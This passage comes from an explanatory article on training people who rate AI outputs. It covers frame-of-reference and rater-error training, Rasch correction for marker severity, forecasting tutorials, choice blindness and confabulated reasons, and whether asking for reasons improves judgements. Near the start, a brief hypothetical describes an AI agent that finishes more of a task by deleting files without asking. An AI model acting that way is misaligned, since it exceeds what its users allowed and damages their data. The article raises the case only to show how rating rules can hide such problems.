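When participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the score group averaged 4.2 out of 7 and the regret group 6.3. This suggests that the score group followed a rule they often thought was wrong. In the van game, they probably disagreed because the rule ignores what happens next, and an algorithm that assumes raters follow the rule can allow for this. With real outputs, a rater may disagree with a rule because it leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a developer teaches raters to prefer whichever AI agent has completed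 more of a task, and one agent gets ahead by deleting files without asking. A well-trained rater would choose that agent even if she objected to the deletions, and the developer would not learn of her objection from her choice.

A fairer test would let people judge by their own goals. Researchers could build one system from the choices of trained raters and another from those of untrained raters, then let both groups use the two systems and say which they would keep, without giving them a rule for deciding. If people preferred the system built from the trained raters' choices, the training would have helped raters express what they wanted. If the training had only made their choices fit the algorithm better, the objection would stand.

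People may also change their choices without any training, because they know a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with a rejection leaving both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI would learn from their decisions. Across five experiments, these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

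The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, so the results don't establish that people want AI to be fairer than they are themselves. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Wouter Kool says that the task may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If people deliberately teach the AI a standard, their choices show developers how they want it to behave, but not how they would behave themselves. If they are only reacting to the situation, their choices may not show either.

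### Teaching people to choose examples

Raters in a preference comparison judge what the developer shows them, but a person who teaches by example also chooses the examples, and can choose them well or badly. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked 160 people to teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. The faces varied in 8 or 16 features, each with two possible values. An angry face, for instance, was any face with raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth.

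The robot kept every rule consistent with the examples so far and responded only when all those rules gave the same answer. With 16 features, a good teacher can convey "angry" in four examples. She shows one angry face, and then another with all 14 irrelevant features reversed. Since both are angry, the robot can dismiss all 14 at once. She then shows a face that is angry except for its eyebrows, and another that is angry except for its mouth, which proves both features are necessary.

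Half the participants got step-by-step instructions for this strategy. The others knew that the best teacher would earn a bonus, but got no advice on how to teach. After the minimum number of examples that could have been enough, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly with guided teachers and 39% with unguided ones. Only one of the 80 unguided people taught perfectly, although another 18 described parts of the strategy in their own words. The guided teachers also finished sooner.

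Even among the 80 people given instructions, only 17 taught perfectly, yet 57 reported no problems, so many must have made mistakes without noticing. Some who did report problems had forgotten which features they had already switched, which a better interface could have prevented.

In a follow-up with 40 people, Cakmak and Thomaz replaced the steps with a rule of thumb: make the angry faces as varied as possible, and make the others almost angry. This helped less than the steps did, apparently because people didn't know how many examples to show. But people can use a rule of thumb when nobody has worked out a perfect strategy, which is usually the case.

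The instructions produced a much larger gain than any that Clark and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the face task has a known best strategy that fits into a few lines of text, while nobody has a comparable strategy for recognising machine writing. People also taught the robot straight after reading the instructions, so the experiment shows that they can follow good advice, but not that they acquired a skill.

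*Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) tested whether scoring people's teaching has a lasting effect. People taught a robot movements by demonstration, and one group saw a score for the quality of their teaching while a control group did not. When the researchers removed the score, they found little sign that people had become better teachers. If this result is typical, a developer may get more from guidance that stays on the screen than from a course that raters take once.

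### The trial that nobody seems to have run

None of these studies randomly assigned raters of language-model answers to training or no training and then measured their accuracy. A non-exhaustive search for such trials from 2025 and 2026 also found none. Researchers have run similar trials with people who rate employees or medical trainees.

AI projects train raters, but mainly to decide who may start work. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a project to build a family of Polish language models, in which raters could begin only once their agreement with expert labels reached a set threshold. For *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, expert raters attended live sessions and had to score 80% on practice tests. Those who fell short received more training.

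A pass rate doesn't show that the training worked, because some raters would have passed without it and others may pass by luck. On a test of 20 items, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of scoring at least 80%. If she can take a second, similar test, her chance of passing rises to 42%, even if she learns nothing in between. The *MENLO* tests also used English examples, so they couldn't show directly whether a rater would judge tone well in another language.

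A proper trial would need only about 67 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain, if raters' true accuracy varies by about 8 points, as in the earlier calculation, and each judges 50 fresh gold items. The untrained group should spend the same amount of time on ordinary rating, because practice alone might help. The researchers should test both groups again a few weeks later, on a different kind of output, and train a reward model on each group's judgements. Training the reward models matters because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' failed case shows, people can learn exactly what a course teaches and the machine can still learn the wrong thing.

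## What trials of rater training found in other fields

Employers, medical schools and examination boards have for decades trained people to judge others' work. Psychologists have compared several training methods, often in randomised trials, which are still lacking for AI raters. Frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters to apply a shared standard, has the best record.

### A standard in ninety minutes

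Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 students to four groups. All of them rated videos in which actors played managers talking to a difficult subordinate. One group first took a course of an hour and a half with the main steps of frame-of-reference training:

1. The trainer defined five dimensions of the manager's job, such as resolving conflict and developing the subordinate.
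2. The trainer described behaviour at different levels of a seven-point scale. A manager who set up a specific development programme, with fixed days to review progress, would earn a 7 for developing the subordinate.
3. The students watched a manager and gave practice ratings.
4. The trainer told them how close they had come to the experts' scores.
5. The group discussed the ratings, then repeated the exercise with a second manager.

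They then rated six new managers. The answer key was the average score from 14 experts, who had studied the scripts beforehand.

A second group took an equally long course on avoiding rating errors. It used the same two practice videos, but the trainer discussed the students' ratings in terms of common errors, such as halo (letting an overall impression of a person affect the score on every dimension) and leniency (scoring everyone too high). A third group took a shortened version of both courses, and the last group had no training.

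| Training | Average distance from the experts' scores, in scale points | Typical correlation with the experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Avoiding errors | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Frame of reference | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 |

The correlations are converted from averages that Pulakos gives on a transformed scale. They measure how well a student ranked the managers on each dimension, while the distances also depend on whether the scores were too high or too low overall. Frame-of-reference training did best on both measures. Error training improved the rankings but did not reliably reduce the distances, and students who received both kinds of training ranked the managers less accurately than those who received frame-of-reference training alone.

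Even the better course improved accuracy on only three of the five dimensions. It didn't help students judge how well a manager established rapport, for example. Pulakos suspects this is because the scale's examples were vaguer for rapport than for developing the subordinate. If so, a course for AI raters would probably work better for a criterion like "cites a source for each claim" than for one like "has a helpful tone".

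### Why warning people about errors did worse

Error training teaches raters to treat high scores, and similar scores on every dimension, as mistakes. But high scores are lenient only if the person didn't deserve them, and similar scores may describe someone who is equally good on every dimension. A trainee can avoid both patterns without looking at anyone's work more carefully.

Several students who took both courses told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. This evidence is anecdotal, and those students also had to absorb twice as much information in the same time. But error training did widen the spread of each manager's scores, which is consistent with students following a rule about the scores. *The effects of frame-of-reference and rater error training on the accuracy*,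 a 1990 Virginia Tech thesis, gives the same explanation, describing error training as a source of new, biased scoring habits.

Hedge (1982), in *Improving the Accuracy of Performance Evaluations*, also found that error training for working supervisors reduced the supposed errors but made the ratings less accurate. Courses on observing performance and on making decisions raised accuracy but left the error measures unchanged or made them worse.

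These results make sense if the error measures have little to do with accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 people and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between the two, so knowing how lenient a rater looked would barely help predict that rater's accuracy.

Developers could easily repeat this mistake by telling raters not to favour long answers. That warning has a better basis than one about leniency, because experiments with known answers have linked length to errors. But a rater might respond by choosing the shorter answer whenever she is unsure, which would replace one systematic error with another. It would be safer to show her some pairs in which the longer answer is better and some in which it is worse, and to explain why each time.

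### How large the gain is

Researchers who combine many trials usually express the gain from training as d, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual raters' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained rater does better than 50% of untrained raters when d is 0, 69% when d is 0.5, and 80% when d is 0.83.

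*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed the field and estimated the effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy at d = 0.83. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) put it at 0.50. The newer figure is the better guide because it draws on more than four times as many studies. Single trials can show much larger effects. The distances in Pulakos's first experiment imply a d of about 2, but that comes from 27 students per group who rated the videos soon after a course built around the same scales.

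An effect of 0.50 would be worth having in AI feedback, but nobody knows whether training would have as large an effect when people judge AI outputs. An effect of that size corresponds to a gain of about five percentage points in accuracy, assuming that each rater judges 50 gold items and that raters vary as much as in the trial proposed at the end of the previous section.

Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which, like the correlations in the table, reflects whether a rater orders people correctly on each dimension. This is encouraging for preference comparisons, where only the order counts.

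### Practice, feedback and content

A frame-of-reference course combines explanations, practice and feedback, so a trial of the whole course can't show which part works. Comparing the course with no training also favours the course, because the untrained group gets no practice. In Pulakos's first experiment, the untrained students only watched and rated the videos.

In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) used a more demanding control group to separate the effects of practice, feedback and course content. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Teaching people how to rate accurately made them agree more with each other but no more accurate than the control group.

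Developers who judge a course by how much raters agree could therefore be badly misled. Long written guidelines resemble the content of such a course, and they might make raters agree more without making them right more often. The finding comes from a single study and needs repeating, but it fits reasonably well with Pulakos's results. Her error-trained group practised on the same videos without learning the experts' scores, and their ratings came hardly any closer to those scores.

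The course also has to match the rating form. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, had 144 students use one of two forms. On the first, they rated how good a manager was on each dimension, from 1 to 7, and on the second, they recorded how often each of 24 specific behaviours had occurred. Some students took a frame-of-reference course. Others memorised the list of behaviours, learned to keep a mental tally, and practised postponing judgement of how good the manager was. A control group did a role-playing exercise instead.

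| Form | Control | Frame-of-reference course | Counting course |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good was the manager? | 1.36 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| How often did each behaviour occur? | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The numbers are average distances from the experts' scores, and the two rows use different scales. Frame-of-reference training did not help on the counting form. Pulakos thinks students who had classed someone as a good manager remembered behaviour that fitted this impression. The counting course helped somewhat with the evaluation form, perhaps because a student who remembers what happened can still work out a rough score.

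A developer who trains raters to give overall scores and later switches them to marking individual errors may therefore lose the benefit of that training. The counting course is also closer to what many AI raters need, because it taught people to notice things. The frame-of-reference course taught them how to score what they noticed.

### What training changes in the scores

Researchers also ran four experiments, with 471 students at three American universities, to test how training changes the sources of variation in ratings. The students rated two executives, each playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. Experienced assessors had judged one executive above average and the other below. Before rating them, 302 students took a 45-minute frame-of-reference course, and the other 169 watched a general video about assessing performance.

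Training made the students' scores more reliable. The difference between the stronger and the weaker performance accounted for 54.6% of the variation in scores among the trained students, compared with 33.5% among the others. Differences between students in how far apart they placed the two executives accounted for 13.0% of the variation among the trained students and 22.8% among the others. The unexplained share was 25.9% among the trained students and 39.3% among the others.

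Most of the improvement was in the ratings of the weaker executive. Both groups gave the stronger one similar scores, but the untrained students scored the weaker one higher than the trained students did on five of six ratings. If training has the same effect on people who rate AI answers, it could help with one of their most serious faults, accepting bad answers.

The evidence for this is limited. With only two videos, the students may have been responding to something else about the executives, such as age or attractiveness. The control group had no practice video, so practice alone might explain the result. The students also barely distinguished between dimensions such as leadership and sensitivity, which accounted for 3.0% of the variation with training and 2.3% without. That may not have been their fault, because the experts had given the weaker executive the same score, 2.7, on four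 of the five dimensions.

### Forty-seven surgeons

Experienced professionals may be harder to train than students because they already have their own standards. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The training was a seven-minute video that defined the terms on the assessment forms and described what different scores should mean. Each surgeon then rated ten recordings of people learning to stitch a wound and tie a knot, which showed only the trainees' gloved hands.

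The trial found no significant effect. The trained surgeons' ratings were more reliable on all three of the main forms, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The intraclass correlation was 0.71 versus 0.46 for an overall mark on a line, 0.46 versus 0.33 for a checklist, and 0.71 versus 0.61 for a set of five-point scales. The research team calculated that each surgeon would have needed to rate about 60 recordings for the trial to have enough statistical power.

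The trial doesn't show that training surgeons is useless, and improvements of this size would matter if they were real. It tested a very short course, with definitions and descriptions but apparently no practice ratings or feedback. If McCusker and Hauenstein are right, the course left out the parts that improve accuracy. The parts it kept should mainly have increased agreement, and the results point in that direction.

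The task may also have been too easy. Any surgeon can recognise a badly tied knot, so the raters had less to learn than they would have with a complicated operation. An AI developer who wants to know whether training works should test it on outputs that untrained raters often misjudge.

### How examination boards keep markers in line

Examination boards need thousands of scripts marked to the same standard, often by people who never meet. Senior examiners typically first agree on marks for a sample of scripts. The other markers study some of these, practise on others, and may start only when their marks come close enough to the agreed ones. Boards then mix more scripts with agreed marks into the ordinary work to catch markers who have become stricter or more lenient, a change known as drift. Data companies use gold items similarly.

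Boards can also correct for differences in severity with the many-facet Rasch model. For a criterion that a script either meets or doesn't, the model takes the probability P that a marker gives the point and sets

ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of the script − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the marker

Suppose two essays are each marked on 20 criteria of difficulty 0, each worth one point. A strict marker with severity 1 gives the first essay 10 points, and a lenient marker with severity −1 gives the second 14. The log of points earned over points missed is ln(10/10), or 0, for the first essay and ln(14/6), or 0.85, for the second. Adding each marker's severity gives a quality of 1 for the first essay and −0.15 for the second. A marker of severity 0 would, on average, give them about 15 and 9 points, so the essay with the lower mark was better.

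The board can estimate severity only if several markers have judged some of the same scripts, or if a chain of shared scripts connects the markers indirectly. A marker who gives fewer points than colleagues for the same scripts is probably strict. Estimating severity separately for each week shows whether it drifts. Like the Dawid-Skene method, the model can't detect an error that all the markers share unless the board adds scripts with agreed marks.

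The basic model also assumes that a strict marker is equally strict with everyone. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* checked this for trainees learning to rate crews, and found that several rated particular crews in ways that didn't fit their usual pattern. A trainer can ask these trainees about those ratings, which is more useful than telling them they are inconsistent.

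In AI feedback, correcting for a rater's severity is useful when raters score answers but irrelevant when they compare two answers, because a strict rater marks both down by the same amount. A preference for longer answers still affects the comparison when the two differ in length.

Exam boards know much more about how to monitor markers than about whether the initial training works. It is also unclear whether experience helps. Several comparisons found little difference in quality between experienced and inexperienced markers' ratings, even though the two groups seemed to think differently while marking. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes the findings on experience as mixed, and cites a study of language tests in which novices and experienced markers were more alike in severity when they scored separate criteria than when they gave one overall mark. Separate criteria may therefore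 replace some of what markers would otherwise learn on the job, at least about how severe to be.

### Forecasts and the experts' answer key

Nearly all the workplace and medical trials measured accuracy as agreement with experts. A trainee whose scores move towards the experts' may have become a better judge, or may have learned what the experts like. Newman, Brodsky and colleagues (2016), in *Frame-of-Reference Training*, trained 21 Harvard Medical School faculty members to rate lectures, partly by showing them how experts had scored the practice lectures. After the course, the faculty members agreed more closely with the experts on a new lecture than they had on a different lecture before it, but either kind of learning could have produced this result. There was also no untrained group, so the second lecture may simply have been easier to rate.

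Pulakos's answer key was stronger than most. Writers had scripted each manager to perform at a chosen level on every dimension, and the experts' average scores closely matched those levels, with a median correlation of 0.93. The experts also agreed with each other. But a script only determines what a manager does, and the people who designed the scale still decide how many points that behaviour deserves.

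Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a probability tutorial of less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

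Over four years, the trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the control group. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. The gain is modest, and it isn't directly comparable with a d of 0.50, because a percentage doesn't account for how much forecasters vary. But nobody could have achieved it by imitating an instructor, since the instructors didn't know what would happen either. These tournaments are therefore the best evidence from any of these fields that a short course can make people's judgements more accurate, not just more alike.

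Unlike a frame-of-reference course, which teaches raters what the judgement should be, the tutorial taught a method for reaching one. People who rate AI answers could learn such methods too, such as working out their own answer before reading the model's. They could also state how likely they are to be right on gold items and then see their Brier scores, which would train them to calibrate their confidence.

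Conformity is useful when a developer has set a rule for the kind of question the psychiatrists disputed, such as whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. A frame-of-reference course is a sensible way to teach that rule. But if the question is whether a proof is valid, copying the experts helps only if the experts are right. A developer can check whether it helps by training raters on experts' scores and then testing them on outputs whose quality is known from another source, such as programs that have passed or failed a thorough set of tests.

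### Managers stay the same, but models change

The workplace trials tested people on material very similar to what they had practised on. Pulakos's students practised on two managers, then rated six others in the same kind of meeting, on the same scales. Examples of AI errors may also go out of date sooner than examples of good and bad management, which stay useful for years. In the study by Russell and colleagues, one of the best raters stopped recognising AI-written articles after a change of model.

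Many faults in AI outputs are also harder to see than the behaviour in the two executive videos. The researchers chose those videos partly because the good and bad behaviour was clear and easy to observe, and the students' main task was to decide how much it should count. Frame-of-reference training can teach a rater that a bug in a long program deserves a low score, but she may still miss the bug when she reads the program.

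Examination boards are perhaps the best guide to dealing with change, because each new exam paper brings new questions and new mistakes. They keep the same procedure but replace the examples with new scripts, and senior examiners agree on the marks. A developer could do the same for each new model, although somebody would first have to find the model's characteristic errors for raters to practise on.

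More general courses might reduce this work. In one experiment, 58 students, most of whom had part-time jobs, took a course that used general materials about rating instead of materials written for a particular set of scales. They gave ratings twice before the course and once after, so the researchers could separate the effect of the course from the effect of repeating the test. The course still improved accuracy. But the students rated only people's work performance, a much narrower range of material than a language model can produce.

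## Can people say why they prefer an answer?

Rater training relies on discussion, in which a trainer asks people why they gave a score and tries to correct their reasoning. Some AI projects also collect a written reason with each choice, as OpenAI did in GDPval, because a click doesn't show what the rater liked. Someone who picks the couplets about the goldfish may like the rhymes, the happy ending or the simple words.

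A machine can learn what to repeat in other answers from a rater's stated reason if that reason drove her choice. If she liked the rhymes but writes that she liked the ending, her explanation will mislead the machine about her taste. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can reliably identify which reasons drove their choices.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a fake consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

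Another of their experiments is closer to what raters do. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating, although all three hardly differed between versions. Students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less. A rater who dislikes an answer's tone could likewise see errors in it and then sincerely report that the errors put her off. This would fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that people reported more factual errors in answers to the wrong question.

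Nisbett and Wilson also measured how many people recognised an influence. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Students explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect. For each expected answer, the researchers calculated

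awareness ratio = people who reported an influence / people who were influenced

They estimated the bottom number of each ratio by taking the number of students who gave the answer after memorising the pair and subtracting the number who gave it without seeing the pair. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, more than twice as many people reported an influence as the pair had swayed, so even the people who reported an influence may have been guessing.

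A developer could do the same for length. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, but 45 of another 100 do when A has no padding, so padding added about 15 votes for A. If three people in the first group mention length, the awareness ratio is 3/15, or 20%.

These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better than their participants' explanations. They discovered the position effect by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. The stockings are also an extreme case, since any reason that mentioned a difference in quality had to be false, whereas two AI answers usually differ in ways a rater can see and name.

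*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair and that the last seemed softest, without knowing why it seemed softest. This defence of introspection may be right, but it is little help to a developer, who needs to know the cause.

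### Swapped photographs

The stockings experiment showed that position had influenced the group's choices, but it couldn't show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

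People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting swaps they identified in an interview afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. Even when people had unlimited time and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps at once. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Some people gave reasons that fit only the face they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation. Other reasons fit only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph now looked solemn. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a swap rated those explanations as just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others.

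A further experiment gave similar results, with 80 people noticing 27.5% of swaps. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, used software to compare the words and meanings of 391 explanations from that experiment. They found very few differences between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones.

The similarity is weak evidence that people normally invent their reasons, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise in the first paper. Many people praised the eyes or the nose, which every face has. Someone who remembers why she liked a face and someone who is making it up can both say "nice eyes", so we can't tell them apart by comparing their wording.

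The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people choose between two jams or two teas, then used double-ended jars to give them the one they had turned down. According to The Psychologist, fewer than 20% realised they were tasting the wrong jam. People seem to do better with their moral and political attitudes. In the research that Wu cites, they notice 33% to 50% of those swaps at once.

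### Raters who explained the wrong answer

Wu tested choice blindness in raters in the same paper as the experiments on corrupted labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After ten of the comparisons, each person saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a request for a reason. In four of the ten cases, it was the answer the person had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate whether this one had been A or B.

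Raters objected in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. In one comparison, about why people call Lucifer the morning star, the rater chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the answer the rater had not chosen, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The rater praised it for "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness.

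| What the rater's explanation contained | Number of explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Of the 111 explanations that fit one answer and contained no objection, 62% fit the rater's original choice, even though only the swapped answer was on the screen. If raters had just described what they saw, nearly all of these explanations would have fit the swapped answer. Many raters seem to have remembered something they liked about their original choice. One wrote that the answer gave more detail on what Columbus wanted to do, which was true only of the original choice.

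The exact shares are less certain because AI models sorted the explanations. Wu reports a manual check and a second round of review, but the second round alone changed 13 classifications. The models also sorted only the explanations that followed a swap. Sorting the others the same way would show how often an explanation fits the rejected answer by accident.

Vague explanations may be a bigger practical problem than invented ones. A comment like "Good response. I like it" may be sincere, but it gives a machine no information beyond the click that recorded the preference.

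### Why people let a swap pass

Raters have little reason to suspect that a website would deliberately misreport what they just clicked. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swapped faces immediately if they had been asked to look for them. A paid rater who notices something odd may assume that the software is faulty, or that complaining will delay her payment.

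Some evidence suggests that people notice more than they report. In Wu's experiment, 11 people objected at least once, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found signs in participants' pupils and behaviour that they had detected some swaps without saying so.

Trust in the experimenter could also contribute. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic tricks with food, notes that the original trick works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen. Wu's result is more striking for that reason, because those raters saw only a screen and still objected less often than people had with photographs. Passages of unfamiliar text may be harder to remember than faces. But the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* suggests that poor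 memory alone doesn't produce the effect.

People may also pay more attention to their actions than to the outcomes. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reported that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. A rater who remembers clicking on an answer, and then reads that she selected the one in front of her, may not check whether she did.

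She may have had a preference even if she didn't notice the swap. She could have compared the two answers carefully, picked the better one and then forgotten the details because nothing depended on remembering them. In that case, her click would still be informative. To find out whether her preference was stable, a developer would have to show her the same pair again later, without deception. Wu leaves that test for future research. The ten-person study with repeated comparisons suggests that raters have some stable preferences, though not very strong or consistent ones.

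Rating platforms don't normally swap answers, either. They record the click before the rater explains it, so a confabulated reason doesn't change the label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations than about how many labels are wrong.

Some preferences seem easy to change. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that, immediately after a swap, people like the rejected option more. If a software fault made a rating platform mix up two answers, the platform could record a wrong explanation and also influence the rater's later choices.

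### Jam and psychology courses

Asking for reasons before a choice is riskier, because giving reasons can change the choice. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with the experts than students who simply tasted and rated the jams.

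Two later retellings give the students' correlations with the experts. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* reports 0.55 for students who only tasted, and Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam* reports 0.11 for those who gave reasons. A fairly small change in a ranking of five jams can produce a difference this large. Swapping the first and third jams in the experts' order gives a rank correlation of 0.6, while swapping the first and fourth gives 0.1.

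Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. People look for reasons they can put into words, and these may not be what made them like the jam. If that also happens with AI outputs, a rater who has to justify her choice might give more weight to length or bullet points, which are easy to describe, and less to whether the answer suited the person who asked.

In their other experiment, 243 students considered nine psychology courses, and former students' opinions were the standard for a good choice. Some students wrote reasons for or against taking each course, others rated how every piece of information affected their interest, and a control group just read the information. Rating everything made students distinguish less between the courses and choose worse ones. Writing reasons had a weaker effect. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, students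 who gave reasons were less likely to register for the best courses, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from the control group's. Long rubrics may lead to worse judgements too, because raters who use them do much the same thing as the students who rated everything.

Whether the changed choices were worse depends on the standard. A student who likes a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake about her own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude after reflection isn't necessarily harmful, and that the new attitude might be better informed. Their assumption that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone is plausible for jam, but much less so for a medical answer containing a mistake stated confidently. According to AcaWiki, reflection could also help people whose first preference was poor, and it didn't change the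 decisions of people who knew more about their own attitudes.

### When giving reasons helped

Giving reasons improved people's judgements in a task where they could point to those reasons in a text. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell and colleagues paid people online to judge how relevant web pages were to a search, and required some of them to support each judgement with a passage from the page. Across about 10,000 judgements, the workers who supplied passages were more reliable, and experienced workers took hardly any longer. A worker who knows she must supply a passage has a good reason to look for one before deciding.

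Others have had raters argue with each other. In *MicroTalk* (2016), Drapeau and colleagues asked some workers to justify their answers to a difficult language task, and others to reconsider after reading arguments from people who disagreed. Individual workers became more accurate. Chen and colleagues built on this in *Cicero* (2019) by having workers who disagreed discuss the case live. One task was to decide whether a sentence stated a particular relation, such as that a person had lived in a city. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems without live discussion.

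Discussion made little difference in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people had already heard both sides of an AI debate and often couldn't check which was right. In the sentence task, by contrast, a worker could point to the words that settled the matter.

### A reason as a claim about the answer

Most of these experiments don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. The experiments with stockings, photographs and AI answers tested whether people give a true account of their choice. The web-page and sentence experiments tested whether giving reasons improves the choice. Giving reasons can improve a choice even if the reasons given aren't the true ones. A rater might pick an answer because she likes its tone, search for a better justification, find a real error in the other answer and report it as her reason. Her account of her motives would be false, but the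 developer would still learn about the error.

The developer can use such a reason without trusting the rater's introspection. If a rater writes "I preferred this answer because the other gives ten times the safe dose", it is hard to verify that the dose determined the preference, but anyone with a reference book can check the dose itself. Reasons are therefore more useful for factual answers than for the goldfish poems, where the developer wants to know what moved the rater.

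The jam experiment conflicts with the web-page experiment, since both tested the quality of the judgement. Timing can't fully explain the difference, because the students analysed their reasons before rating the jams. A more likely explanation is that people can quote the passage that makes a page relevant, but struggle to describe what makes a jam taste good. If so, asking for reasons first should help raters find a bug or a wrong date, but could make them worse at judging tone. For tone, it would be safer to record the choice first and treat the explanation as a guess about the reasons for it. None of these experiments compared the two orders on AI answers, so this is still a hypothesis.

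How the developer asks may also matter. University of Colorado lecture notes on verbal reports say that people are more often wrong about their reasons after a delay, or when the cause was something that didn't happen. A rater should therefore explain her choice while both answers are on the screen. A separate question about what each answer left out might reveal reasons she would otherwise miss.

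A developer can test a stated reason by changing the answer. If raters say they preferred an answer for its list of steps, the developer can rewrite the list as a paragraph and show the revised answer to a new group of similar raters. If just as many prefer it, the list probably wasn't the reason.

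## Formats for drawing out judgement, and what machines learn from each

A developer can ask a rater to choose between two answers, score an answer or write a criticism of it. A machine learns something different from each format.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question that shows how the formats differ. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula multiplies his weight by 0.3 and by his base deficit, a measure of excess acid. His base deficit is 40, so the result is 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is also dangerous. Suppose a model does the calculation correctly, repeats the patient's blood values, and advises giving all 780 within four hours.

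### One wrong dose in six formats

| Format | What a rater might record | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The other answer, which recommends 150, is better | A reward model learns to score the other answer higher |
| Numerical rating | 2 out of 10 | A reward model learns to predict the number |
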